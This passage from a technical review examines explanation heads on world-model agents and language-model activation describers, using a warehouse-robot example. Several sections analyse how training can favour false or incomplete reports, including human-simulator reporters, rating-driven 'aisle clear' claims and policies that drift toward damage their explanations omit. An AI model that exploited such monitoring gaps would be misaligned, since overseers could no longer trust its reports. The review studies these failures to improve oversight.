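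The researchers then made colour, shape and texture perfectly correlated during training, so that the right object was unusual in all three ways and agents could earn the full reward by using any one of them. In the test, a different object stood out on each feature. Agents trained without explanations chose the object with the odd colour 55% of the time and the one with the odd texture 15% of the time. When the training explanations mentioned only texture, agents chose by texture 86% of the time. When the explanations mentioned only shape or only colour, agents chose by that feature 88% and 96% of the time, respectively.

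The reward was the same in every condition, so the wording of the explanations determined which rule the agents learned. This is valuable when the writers mention the right feature. But if everyone in the warehouse wears an orange vest during the robot's training, and the target descriptions say "orange vest ahead" whenever a person is near, a robot with a connected head could learn to slow down for vests but not for a visitor in a grey coat. With a detached head, the descriptions would not influence what the robot slows down for, although it could still learn the same habit from its rewards.

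Several control experiments show when explanations help:

- When only position or colour could be the odd feature, agents without explanations learned just as fast. These are the easiest features to pick up from images.
- Explanations drawn at random from other possible rooms gave no benefit, so the gain did not come merely from having an extra prediction task.
- Explanations supplied as an input, with nothing to predict, did not help either.
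- Learning to reconstruct the images was no substitute, even though an image contains far more information than a sentence about it.

The explanations helped because they pointed to features that the agent needed and would otherwise have neglected. Researchers now apply the same idea to robots that start from large pretrained models. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) uses an extra head to align a robot policy's internal activity with written reasoning about each phase of a movement, then discards the head after training.

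### When a connected head does harm

An extra head can also damage an agent that already works well. *Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. To this policy, which was built on a pretrained vision-language model, they added a head that predicts a heat map of where the gripper will next touch something. The head produces no language, but as with an explanation head, engineers must choose whether its loss should reach the rest of the network.

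The policy completed 93.1% of tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, without the head and 85.5% with the head connected. Most of the drop came from tasks where the scene offers several plausible targets and only the instruction identifies the right one, where success fell to 62%. An and colleagues argue that the pretrained model's language ability is hard to acquire and easy to corrupt, and that the heat-map loss overwrote part of it.

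Success rose to 96.2% when An and colleagues put a stop-gradient in front of the head and also fed one of the head's intermediate features back into the part of the network that chooses movements. With the stop-gradient alone, success would have stayed at about 93.1%.

Feeding features back to the policy would be a poor choice for an explanation head that isn't supposed to affect the agent. No gradient from the heat-map loss reaches the pretrained model, but that loss still trains the feature the policy acts on, and in the best version the policy came to rely on that feature. If reviewers' ratings trained an explanation head connected this way, the ratings would influence the robot's movements even with a correctly placed stop-gradient.

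Connecting a head thus seems to have helped an agent in a simulated kitchen and clearly hurt a pretrained robot policy. One likely reason is that the kitchen agent was learning from scratch with little reward to guide it, so extra facts helped, while the pretrained policy already had a good representation that training through the head could damage.

### Reading agents that have finished training

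When the agent is frozen, the head can no longer affect performance, so the only question left is how much the head can read from the agent. Wu and colleagues give the best measurement of this for a Dreamer world model. To train their 11-billion-parameter vision-language model, they collected a few hundred recordings of the robot arm for each task and wrote the target descriptions by hand.

The researchers themselves judged 82% of the descriptions correct, averaged over two tasks, picking up a cup and picking up a bag of chips. A version of the same language model trained on the same data, but given the current image and the planned movements with no latent states, reached only 37%. The world model's predictions evidently supplied most of the information the descriptions needed.

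Wu and colleagues also ran a test that Somniloquy's evaluation lacks. They let the robot carry out the plan, encoded the resulting images, and gave the language model those latent states instead of the predicted ones. Accuracy was 85%, so the world model's prediction errors accounted for only about 3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The other 15 points came from facts missing from the latent state or from errors in reading it. Running the same test on connected and detached versions of Somniloquy would show which part of the system the translation gradient changes.

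The descriptions were good enough to guide the robot's actions. The language model read its own descriptions of six candidate plans and chose the one that best fitted the instruction. This selection involved no training, and it raised success on the cup task from 30% to 80% in 20 trials. A simple classifier trained on the same latent states did equally well with the original instructions. When Wu and colleagues said that the cup's handle was covered in oil, the classifier's success fell to zero, while the system that used descriptions stayed at 80%.

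A language model can sometimes describe the effects of an agent's actions well without a world model. In *Describe-Then-Act*, Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, DILLO, to read the latent state of a fixed robot policy and the next few actions the policy proposed. DILLO predicts in words what those actions will do, such as "the gripper goes left and forward", and whether they will advance the task. A larger model with access to the simulator wrote the training examples.

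Pappa and colleagues base the design on what they call the latent sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that the latent state $z_t$ and the planned actions $a_{t:t+k}$ carry about as much information about the outcome $y_{t+k}$ as the full record of observations does:

$$I(o_{t:t+k};\, y_{t+k}) \approx I\big((z_t, a_{t:t+k});\, y_{t+k}\big)$$

If this held in general, detaching would barely reduce accuracy, since the latent state would already contain whatever the head needed. The evidence is mixed. Pappa and colleagues checked whether descriptions gave the right directions of movement, and compared DILLO with a captioning model that was given the actual outcome. On three MetaWorld tasks, the larger version of DILLO scored higher than the captioner on opening a drawer (0.71 to 0.61), but lower on playing soccer (0.59 to 0.63) and sweeping an object into a hole (0.55 to 0.73). The captioner had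 only three examples to learn from, so a trained one would probably have scored higher. The paper also reports results for LIBERO, but the figures for two different measures are identical, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

DILLO's verdicts were more reliable than its descriptions. The larger version was right 91.4% of the time on the MetaWorld tasks and about 87% on average across five groups of LIBERO tasks. When the policy proposed five options at a time and DILLO rejected those it predicted would fail, the success rate rose by up to 15 points, and by an average of 7 points across all eight settings. The 15-point gains amount to 3 extra successes in 20 episodes. On LIBERO-90, the group with the widest variety of tasks, the success rate fell slightly, from 71.4% to 70.5%.

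Learning to write descriptions also improved DILLO's judgement. On LIBERO, the policy alone had an average success rate of 74.7%. The full system raised this to 78.9%, while a version of the larger model trained only to give verdicts lowered it to 72.2%. The head can therefore gain some of the benefit of explanation training without any change to the agent.

The MetaWorld policies, like the plain agent, learned from reward alone. A detached decoder could not identify object shapes from the plain agent, but DILLO could still read a good deal from the MetaWorld policies. This is probably because DILLO's descriptions cover the gripper, the object and the distance between them, all of which a policy has to track to open a drawer, whereas the plain agent could explore without distinguishing a chair from a teddy.

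Pappa and colleagues also have to realign DILLO's input layers for each new policy architecture, because DILLO reads the policy's latent state and each architecture arranges that state differently.

### What the cost depends on

How much accuracy the explanations lose depends mainly on whether the agent's own training makes it record the facts that people want described. The warehouse robot must represent shelves, crates and people to drive, so a detached head should describe these well. The robot doesn't need to record whether a person looks hurried or what is printed on a crate's label. A detached head asked about those details may produce fluent guesses, because its training rewards the most likely answer when the latent state doesn't contain the correct one.

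How much detaching the head hurts the agent's performance depends on whether the explanation loss would have taught the agent something useful that it was not already learning. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests this in small tasks with a hidden state that the agent has to track. Training the agent to predict the true state added almost nothing in simple tasks, where a good learning algorithm had already learned the state from reward. It helped more in complex tasks and with a weaker algorithm.

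The effect of detaching a head can vary widely between tasks, even within a single system. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), an auxiliary head shapes the latent state of a world model used for planning. The head raised the planner's success rate from 91.2% to 95.2% on one task, from 66.4% to 70.0% on another, and from 1.1% to 81.2% on a third task with three balls. With a stop-gradient in front of the head, the planner's success rate would have been 4 points lower on the first task, and it would have failed almost every time on the third.

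The effect of the extra loss also depends on what it trains the model to predict. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) found that training a world model to predict the quantities that define success improved its planning, while predicting other quantities did not change the success rate. Most explanations include both kinds of quantity. For example, "I will carry the blue crate down aisle four" names an aisle that the planner needs and a colour that it may not.

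These results suggest a way to recover much of the lost accuracy without reconnecting the head. If the robot's designers know that it should keep track of people behind shelves, they can train the world model to predict those people's positions, using simulator records as targets, and leave the explanation head detached. Das and colleagues similarly took the gap on shape questions as a sign that agents need better predictive losses. The extra loss still shapes the latent state, so the designers have to choose its targets carefully. But because it compares predictions with recorded positions, the robot can't lower it by making its explanations sound better.

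## What a detached head learns to say

A stop-gradient prevents the explanation loss from updating the agent, but it doesn't weaken that loss. The loss trains only the explanation head, moving its parameters towards whatever scores well.

A head that learns from a narrator's descriptions scores well by writing what the narrator would have written, so even a perfectly trained head describes the robot accurately only where the narrator did. It also learns the narrator's vocabulary. If the narrator calls everything on the floor "an obstacle", the head will not write "a dropped glove", even if the latent state contains enough information to identify the glove.

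The head can avoid repeating the narrator's random mistakes, but it learns the systematic ones. Suppose the narrator names the wrong aisle in 5% of its descriptions, at random. The best head then gives the right aisle a probability of 95%, and if it always writes the most probable word, it never repeats the mistake. Now suppose a bug makes the narrator describe anyone who stands still as a shelf. The head can predict this mistake from the latent state, so it learns to repeat it, and more data from the same narrator makes it more certain of the wrong description.

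Training on ratings teaches the head to say what reviewers approve of. Suppose reviewers give 5 points to "the aisle is clear", 3 to an honest account of a close pass, and 0 to any description they find to be false. If they check one plan in five against the recording, a false "clear" earns an average of $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ points, so training favours it over the honest account. Reviewers would have to check more than two plans in five for the honest account to score higher. The people in the aisle get a false description even though the robot's driving doesn't change.

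### Translating the latent state or predicting the reviewer

Systematic mistakes are hardest to remove when the people who write the targets can see less than the agent has recorded. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences would tamper with the camera to make it show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that image correctly, the system has to represent the tampering in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second head, the *reporter*, which reads this state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

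*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes two reporters that training might produce. A *direct translator* converts the system's internal state into terms that people use. A *human simulator* uses the state only to work out what the camera will show, and then predicts what a person would conclude from the footage.

Both could arise in the warehouse. Suppose reviewers write the target descriptions by watching the robot's camera recordings, and a raised crate sometimes blocks the camera as the robot passes someone. The robot saw the person earlier, so its latent state still records them.

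| Situation | Latent state | Reviewer's target | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | Nobody near | "Clear" | "Clear" | "Clear" |
| Person in view | Person near | "Person ahead" | "Person ahead" | "Person ahead" |
| Person hidden by the crate | Person near | "Clear" | "Person ahead" | "Clear" |

If the training data contains only empty aisles and people in plain view, the translator and the simulator have the same loss. Adding hidden people favors the simulator, because reviewers wrongly label those aisles "clear". For each such label, a translator that gives "clear" a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to the loss, while a simulator that gives it 0.95 adds only 0.05. Keeping only the labels that reviewers feel sure of would not help much, because they can't tell from the recording that they have missed someone.

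Training won't necessarily produce a simulator. A translator can use the latent state, which already contains "person near" in some form, whereas a simulator has to model both the camera's view and the reviewer's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that translation would be the most natural solution, but they worry that a capable system may represent the world so differently from us that predicting a person's answer is easier than translating.

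Better targets can favour translation over simulating an observer. Christiano and colleagues considered asking a person to tamper with the camera and then label the result, since that person knows what happened. They objected that a reporter could still pass by simulating a more thorough observer, and would then fail on tampering that no human would think of. The warehouse case is simpler, because a worker can hide behind the crate and write down where they stood. Labels from a narrator like Somniloquy's, which reads a simulator's full record, also favour translation, but only for the facts they cover, and with no guarantee in real situations that the simulator never produced.

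The Alignment Research Center also ran a contest for training methods that would favour the translator even when the labels cannot. Its *ELK prize results* reviews the 197 entries and gives a counterexample to most of the main approaches. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers vary between situations that look identical on camera, because a simulator's answers would not vary. But a simulator could still earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the image. For the robot, that would mean mentioning a hidden person in some plans at random, whether or not anyone was there.

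There may also be a deeper obstacle, which the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates with prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$, for a random $a$ smaller than $n$. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$, whatever the value of $a$. Someone with only this test could not tell 561 from a prime. If a system's predictions of normal and tampered images were equally hard to tell apart, no loss function could train a reporter to report the tampering. The post gives only about a 20% chance that some general principle rules this out. The robot's case looks easier, because if its policy steers around the hidden person, the latent state must already distinguish that situation from an empty aisle in a form that another network can use.

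### Information the policy never uses

Even a perfect direct translator can mislead people about why the robot acts, because a latent state usually contains more information than the policy needs. Suppose the state records the distance $d$ to the nearest person and the colour $c$ of the crate, and the policy sets the speed to $v = 0.5\,d$. The head outputs, "I am slowing down because the crate is red." The crate is red, but the robot would have slowed as much for a blue one, since $\partial v / \partial c = 0$. Dreamer agents probably store many facts that their policies don't use, because their world models learn to reconstruct whole images.

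Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, make this distinction the centre of their work on explaining agents. They want a method of explanation to meet five requirements:

- **Grounded:** the explanations use terms that people understand.
- **Flexible:** the method can produce explanations in different forms, such as sentences or categories.
- **Minimally interfering:** it disturbs the agent's training and operation as little as possible.
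- **Scalable:** it works for networks of any size.
- **Faithful:** the explanations describe the agent accurately.

An explanation head, which Roy and colleagues call a decoder, does well on the first four, especially with a stop-gradient in front of it. Its weakness is faithfulness, which they divide into two kinds. *Correlational faithfulness* is how closely the agent's behaviour agrees with the explanation. *Causal faithfulness* is how much changing the explanation would change the behaviour to match.

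An ordinary decoder can have the first kind but never the second. If $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$, the agent and the head compute

$$s_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, s_t), \qquad \pi_t = h(s_t), \qquad z_t = g(s_t)$$

where $f$ updates the latent state, $h$ is the policy, $\pi_t$ gives the probabilities of its actions, and $g$ is the head that produces the explanation $z_t$. Neither $f$ nor $h$ takes $z_t$ as an input. Engineers could replace "person at the corner" with "the aisle is clear" and the robot would still slow down. A stop-gradient isn't the cause of this, since it acts only in the backward pass. The explanation has no effect because nothing downstream reads it.

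### Feeding explanations back to the agent

Roy and colleagues tried to make explanations causal by giving the agent its own explanations as an input. They tested this in DaxDucks, a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, where each outer room contains an identical duck. Every duck has one of four made-up names, such as "dax" or "gavagai", and the agent can read a duck's name only by entering the room and looking at it. The agent starts each trial in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" and earns a reward for touching the right duck. The names have a 10% chance of being reshuffled between trials and otherwise stay the same, so the agent has to remember which duck is where to do well.

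The agent described in its messages where it believed the ducks were. In one version the messages assigned each name to a room, and in another they were sentences about the duck the agent had to find. The head learned to produce both kinds of message from the ducks' true locations.

To measure correlational faithfulness, the researchers checked how much probability the message assigned to the room the agent visited next. For causal faithfulness, they inserted a message that placed the duck in a random room and counted how often the agent went there.

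The ordinary decoder had reasonable correlational faithfulness and, as expected, no causal faithfulness. Roy and colleagues then built a *re-routed decoder*, which feeds the message into the next update of the latent state:

$$s_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, s_t)$$

This raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance. Almost everything in the message is already in $s_t$, so the agent gains little by learning to use it.

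*Causal Self-Talk* gives the agent a reason by sometimes taking its memory away. During training, the researchers replace the current state $s_t$ with the state from the start of the episode, $s_0$, but keep the current message. The agent can then find out where the ducks are only by using the message, as someone with amnesia might use a note. Three variants differ in what the agent should do with it:

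- **CST-RL** erases the memory while the agent is acting, with a 3% chance at each step, and trains it to earn as much reward as it can from there.
- **CST-MR** works on recorded experience and trains the agent to rebuild the latent state it would have had, by reducing $\lVert s^{\text{reset}}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$.
- **CST-PD** also works on recorded experience, but trains the agent to choose the same actions as it would have with its memory intact.

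With messages that assigned names to rooms, all three variants greatly increased causal faithfulness, while correlational faithfulness stayed about the same. Results were weaker when the messages were sentences, perhaps because each sentence covered only one duck. CST-RL still had a large effect and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or had no effect. The researchers could also guide the agent to higher reward by inserting true messages about ducks that had just moved.

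To make an inserted message effective, the researchers also reset the agent's memory, so these tests show only that an agent without a memory follows its messages. In normal operation the agent has both memory and messages, and the experiments don't establish which one determines where it goes. A warehouse robot trained this way might act on "person at the corner" after a reset but ignore it when the message conflicts with its memory. Roy and colleagues suggest also reverting to later states during training, so that the agent learns to combine a message with what it remembers.

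Making explanations causal also undoes part of what the stop-gradient achieved. Training the explanations can now change the driving, as with the heat-map head whose features fed back into a robot's policy. If reviewers prefer the explanation "the aisle is clear", training on that preference could make the robot speed up. The agent's own training may also start to shape the explanations, favouring messages that lead to high reward.

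Roy and colleagues suggest that the effects on training could "in principle" be contained by controlling where gradients flow, for example by updating only the parameters of $f$, or by adding self-talk to an agent that has already been trained. They did not test this. Updating only $f$ would leave the parameters of the head and the policy unchanged, but both use the latent state that $f$ produces as input, so the robot's behaviour could still change.

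They also warn that CST-RL may have worked so well because accurate messages earned the most reward in DaxDucks. In a warehouse, they could earn less than inaccurate ones. Suppose the robot slows almost to a stop whenever a message mentions a person, even one thirty metres away. If reward can influence the messages, those that leave out distant people will earn more than accurate ones, and only the head's targets will counteract this. CST-PD is safer in this respect because it trains the agent to reproduce its current behaviour rather than improve on it. The robot would remain over-cautious, and its messages would still have to mention the distant people who make it slow down.

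### Testing descriptions of frozen language models

The largest body of recent evidence about detached heads comes from language models. A language model computes long vectors called *activations* as it processes text, and these are as unreadable as a robot's latent states. Researchers freeze the model and train a second one, the describer, to put these vectors into words.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describers to answer questions about activations, using about a million examples with known answers. They then tested the describers on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, each model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The describer named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and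 the describer had to state those facts from the activations produced by a person's name alone. Accuracy was about 14% for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80% of questions about these facts correctly, though it is unclear how much of this information was in the activations the describer received.

The describers often guessed wrong and expressed no doubt, because their training didn't reward expressing uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that even when a describer states its confidence, that confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is right. The same paper cites a test on safety questions in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A describer's failure to mention a subject is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn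 Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and the describer being able to put it into words, and examines describers with blind spots for particular concepts.

A correct answer from the describer doesn't prove that the answer came from the target model's knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained describer with a language model that saw only the original text and the question. With Llama 3, both were right 64% of the time, and with Ministral, the text-only model was right 68% of the time and the describer 61%. When the researchers gave the describer and the target model different knowledge, the descriptions often reflected what the describer knew. This resembles the human simulator, since the describer recovers the input from the activations and then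 works out an answer itself.

More recent results are somewhat more favorable to describers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions contained information that the model held but could not report when asked.

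These descriptions came from a *natural language autoencoder*, which needs almost no target descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one network to turn an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a second to turn the text back into an activation. The describer's reward is higher when the error

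$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

is smaller, where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the second network. No narrator or reviewer scores the text, but a narrator's influence remains. The researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the style of those summaries persisted through all the later training.

The method has helped Anthropic investigate its own models. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

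Many of the details in the descriptions are false, however. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the source text. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up more than half of the text. For a passage giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". It had the subject right and the name wrong, which fits the finding by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that claims about general themes are more reliable than specific ones. (An unsupported claim can still describe something in the model, such as a guess about what comes next, so these figures don't measure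 errors about the model's own processing.)

Training for better reconstruction doesn't remove the false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In the three models that Lek and colleagues retrained, it rose as reconstruction improved. An invented name can still earn some reward because it indicates to the second network that the passage concerns someone's real name. Lek and colleagues also tried a reward that depends on the whole range of activations a description could fit. This reward kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims.

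*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well the text separates truth from falsehood. The second network scored how well different accounts fitted an activation. The true account scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but higher than a version with one false claim inserted only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from chance. For a warehouse manager, this would be like having explanations that reliably identify the robot's chosen plan but may be wrong about whether anyone is in the aisle.

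One remedy is to penalise false claims directly, but this brings back the problem of pleasing a rater. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate when used for only the final 50 training steps. When used throughout training, it made them vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to mark as false.

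Autoencoders can also test causal faithfulness without feeding explanations back during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". They edited the description of the model's activation to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In a second experiment, the user had asked for an odd number, but the model gave even ones because its instructions mentioned a reward for them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This result is stronger evidence of causal faithfulness because the edit did not contain the answer it produced.

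It is less certain whether descriptions can reveal which information a model relied on. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B questions with a misleading hint and tested whether the descriptions showed when the hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved over the first 100 training steps and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

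Engineers could run the editing test on a frozen copy of the warehouse robot. They would first train a second network to turn explanations back into latent states. Then they would change "aisle four is empty" to "there is a person in aisle four", add the resulting difference in latent state to the robot's state in a simulator, and see whether its route changes. The robot that goes into service would never learn from the edited explanations. If the route stayed the same, the engineers would still have to find out whether the policy ignores that information or the second network failed to convert the words into a state the policy can use.

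## How explanations reach the policy through an overseer's reward

A stop-gradient keeps the explanation head's loss from changing the agent's parameters, but an explanation can still change the agent if an overseer reads it and adjusts the reward. Suppose a warehouse manager reads "I will hit the shelf in aisle four" and lowers the robot's reward for that trip. The policy learns from the lower reward, so the explanation has changed the agent even though the head is correctly detached.

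### Learning from the value of a reward

Let the policy have parameters $\psi$ and choose action $a$ in latent state $s$ with probability $\pi_\psi(a \mid s)$. If the action earns reward $R(a)$, the expected reward is

$$J(\psi) = \sum_a \pi_\psi(a \mid s)\, R(a)$$

Changing $\psi$ changes how likely each action is, but not what an action earns once the robot has taken it. The slope is therefore

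$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \psi} = \sum_a R(a)\, \frac{\partial \pi_\psi(a \mid s)}{\partial \psi}$$

The robot can't compute this sum directly, because it would have to try every action from the same state. But the slope of a logarithm gives $\partial \pi / \partial \psi = \pi\, \partial \log \pi / \partial \psi$, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the actions that the policy actually takes:

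$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \psi} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\psi}\!\left[ R(a)\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\psi(a \mid s)}{\partial \psi} \right]$$

The robot can estimate this by acting, noting the reward and multiplying it by the slope of the action's log-probability. This is the *score-function estimator*, which many papers call Reinforce. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, point out that it needs the reward's value but not its derivative. It therefore works even when the reward jumps or comes from a process that nobody can write as a formula, such as a manager who reads a sentence and types a number.

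Now let the reward depend on an explanation. If $s'$ is the latent state that follows the action, $g_\phi$ the head and $c$ the overseer's deduction, then

$$R(a) = r_{\text{task}}(a) - c\big(g_\phi(\mathrm{sg}(s'))\big)$$

Since $\mathrm{sg}(s')$ has the same value as $s'$, the head produces the same explanation with or without the stop-gradient, so the deduction, the reward and the estimated slope are also unchanged. The stop-gradient removes the derivative of the deduction with respect to $s'$, but the estimator never uses that derivative.

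When the robot takes a series of actions, the estimator multiplies each action's slope by the total reward that comes after it. An explanation at the end of a trip can therefore change the probability of a turn near the beginning.

Dreamer's own training code shows that a policy can learn from a quantity inside a stop-gradient. Apart from a term that encourages exploration, the policy loss that Hafner and colleagues use in DreamerV3 is

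$$-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t^\lambda - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}\right) \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R_t^\lambda$ is the estimated return, $v(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate and $S$ measures how widely returns vary. The gradient flows only through $\log \pi$, and the return sets its size and sign. Unlike DreamerV2, DreamerV3 uses this method for continuous control too. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues keep only the sign of the difference between return and estimate. A small deduction can then matter as much as a large one, provided it turns a better-than-expected outcome into a worse-than-expected one.

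The earlier backpropagation test would not detect this, because the gradient of the explanation loss is still zero at every agent parameter. Comparing whole training runs would detect it, but only if the overseer reads and acts on the explanations in the run with the explanation head.

### Two routes and a missing word

Suppose the robot can fetch a crate by route A or route B and currently chooses each half the time. Route A is faster, but the robot hits a shelf and dents a carton, and the head's explanations include this. On route B, the robot crushes a cable cover on the floor. The narrator that supplied the head's training examples had no sentence for cable covers, so the head's explanations leave out this damage.

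| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Deduction for a reported breakage | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reward the policy learns from | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reward if both breakages cost 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The policy has one adjustable number, or *logit*, for each route, and a higher logit makes that route more likely. At equal probabilities, the slope of $\log \pi(A)$ with respect to A's logit is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the slope of $\log \pi(B)$ is $-0.5$. Without the deduction, the expected gradient on A's logit is

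$$0.5 \times 1.0 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times 0.8 \times (-0.5) = +0.05$$

With the deduction, it is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.10$$

The deduction reverses the direction of learning. After ten average updates with a step size of 1, the robot would choose route A about 16% of the time, compared with 72% if the manager had ignored the explanations.

Route A still earns a positive reward after the deduction, so a single trip along it raises A's logit by 0.2. A trip along B lowers it by 0.4, so the updates favor B on average. Training programs usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes the update from a single trip less noisy. With a baseline of 0.6, a trip along either route changes A's logit by −0.10.

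If the manager had known about the cable cover and deducted 0.6 for that too, the rewards would have been 0.4 and 0.2, and the gradient would again have been +0.05. Route A is therefore better by the manager's own standard, and acting on incomplete explanations gave a worse result than ignoring them would have. With complete explanations, the deductions would have been harmless here, and they would have been useful if only one route had broken something.

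Training appears to the manager to be working, because the share of trips with a reported breakage falls from a half towards zero. But the robot still breaks something on every trip. The head's parameters haven't changed, so it describes any given trip as accurately as before. The policy, however, now takes more of the trips that the head describes badly, so accuracy measured early in training will overstate how much the manager can learn from the explanations later.

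*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the same problem for agents that learn from human judgements. In its examples, an agent carries out tasks on a user's computer, and the person judging it sees only a log file. When failures can stay out of the log, training can favour a policy whose results the person systematically overestimates. Training can also favour a policy that does worse work to avoid being underestimated, for instance by producing a long log the person doesn't want. Similarly, if the manager deducted reward for vague explanations, the warehouse robot might learn to take a slower, well-lit route because its explanation head describes that route in more detail.

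### Policies that backpropagate through the reward

Some agents, like the first Dreamer, backpropagate from a differentiable reward through the world model to the action instead of using the score-function estimator. *VisFly-Lab* (2026), which trains controllers for small drones, calls this gradient first-order, and calls the score-function gradient zeroth-order because it doesn't differentiate the dynamics. The first-order gradient is usually less noisy, but it also becomes erratic when small changes in an action have large, irregular effects. *SuperMimic* (2026) trains humanoid robots with first-order gradients, using a learned world model so that the simulator doesn't have to provide them.

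For these agents, the stop-gradient does block the route through the head. Suppose a robot's policy chooses a speed $a$, the world model predicts a latent state $s = a$, and the task reward is also $a$. The head outputs a danger score of $0.5\,\mathrm{sg}(s)$, and a program deducts three times that score. The total reward is $a - 1.5a = -0.5a$, so the robot earns more by slowing down. The table shows the slope each method would give.

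| How the policy learns | Connected head | Detached head |
|---|---|---|
| Score-function estimator | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Backpropagation through the reward | −0.5 | +1 |

With a detached head, backpropagation finds only the slope of the task reward. The robot speeds up, although this lowers its total reward. (The head outputs a number here because backpropagating through a sentence would need some way to approximate the choice of words.)

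The block is easily lost when the reward is learned. *Dream to Control* trains a reward model to predict recorded rewards from the latent state instead of computing them from a formula. If those records include the overseer's deductions, the reward model in this example learns to predict $-0.5s$, and backpropagating through it gives a slope of −0.5 that bypasses the detached head. The critic can pass on this gradient in the same way, since it learns to predict totals that include the deduction. In SuperMimic, each head of the world model is either learned or computed analytically. A learned reward head would reproduce an overseer's deductions, while an analytic one would leave the block in place if it called the detached head directly and the policy used no critic.

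Deductions in the recorded rewards also affect the world model, because a Dreamer agent's reward-prediction loss helps shape its latent state. The encoder will therefore tend to keep information that predicts the overseer's reactions. This effect may be modest in DreamerV3, whose performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct images.

### Somniloquy's policies trained on translations

Barker and Leonetti provide the most direct evidence of how strong the reward path can be. They trained new policies with Somniloquy's translations as the only reward.

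Barker and Leonetti worked in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent receives instructions such as "go to the red key". They trained a world model and a translator on data from an agent that moved at random for 50,000 steps. The environment gave no reward, and the narrator's descriptions covered only which objects the agent had gone to and whether it had moved. They then froze the world model and the translator and trained four policies from scratch inside the world model. The goals were a red key, a blue ball, a green ball and a purple box.

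For each imagined rollout $s_{0:t}$, the program translated the latent states up to each step and checked whether the goal sentence appeared in the translation. The reward was

$$R(s_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the goal first appears in the translation at step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the rollout ended there. Searching a text for a phrase gives a yes or a no and has no useful slope, so no gradient could pass from the reward through the translator. The policies learned by DreamerV3's usual method, from the ones and zeros alone.

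After 100 policy updates, all four policies reached their goals in every test episode in the real environment, matching policies trained with a reward model that had learned from the true goal states. A simpler scheme translated the whole rollout and rewarded its last state. This slowed learning inside the world model because it gave credit to steps taken after the agent had reached the goal, but policies trained this way also succeeded every time in the real environment by the 100th update.

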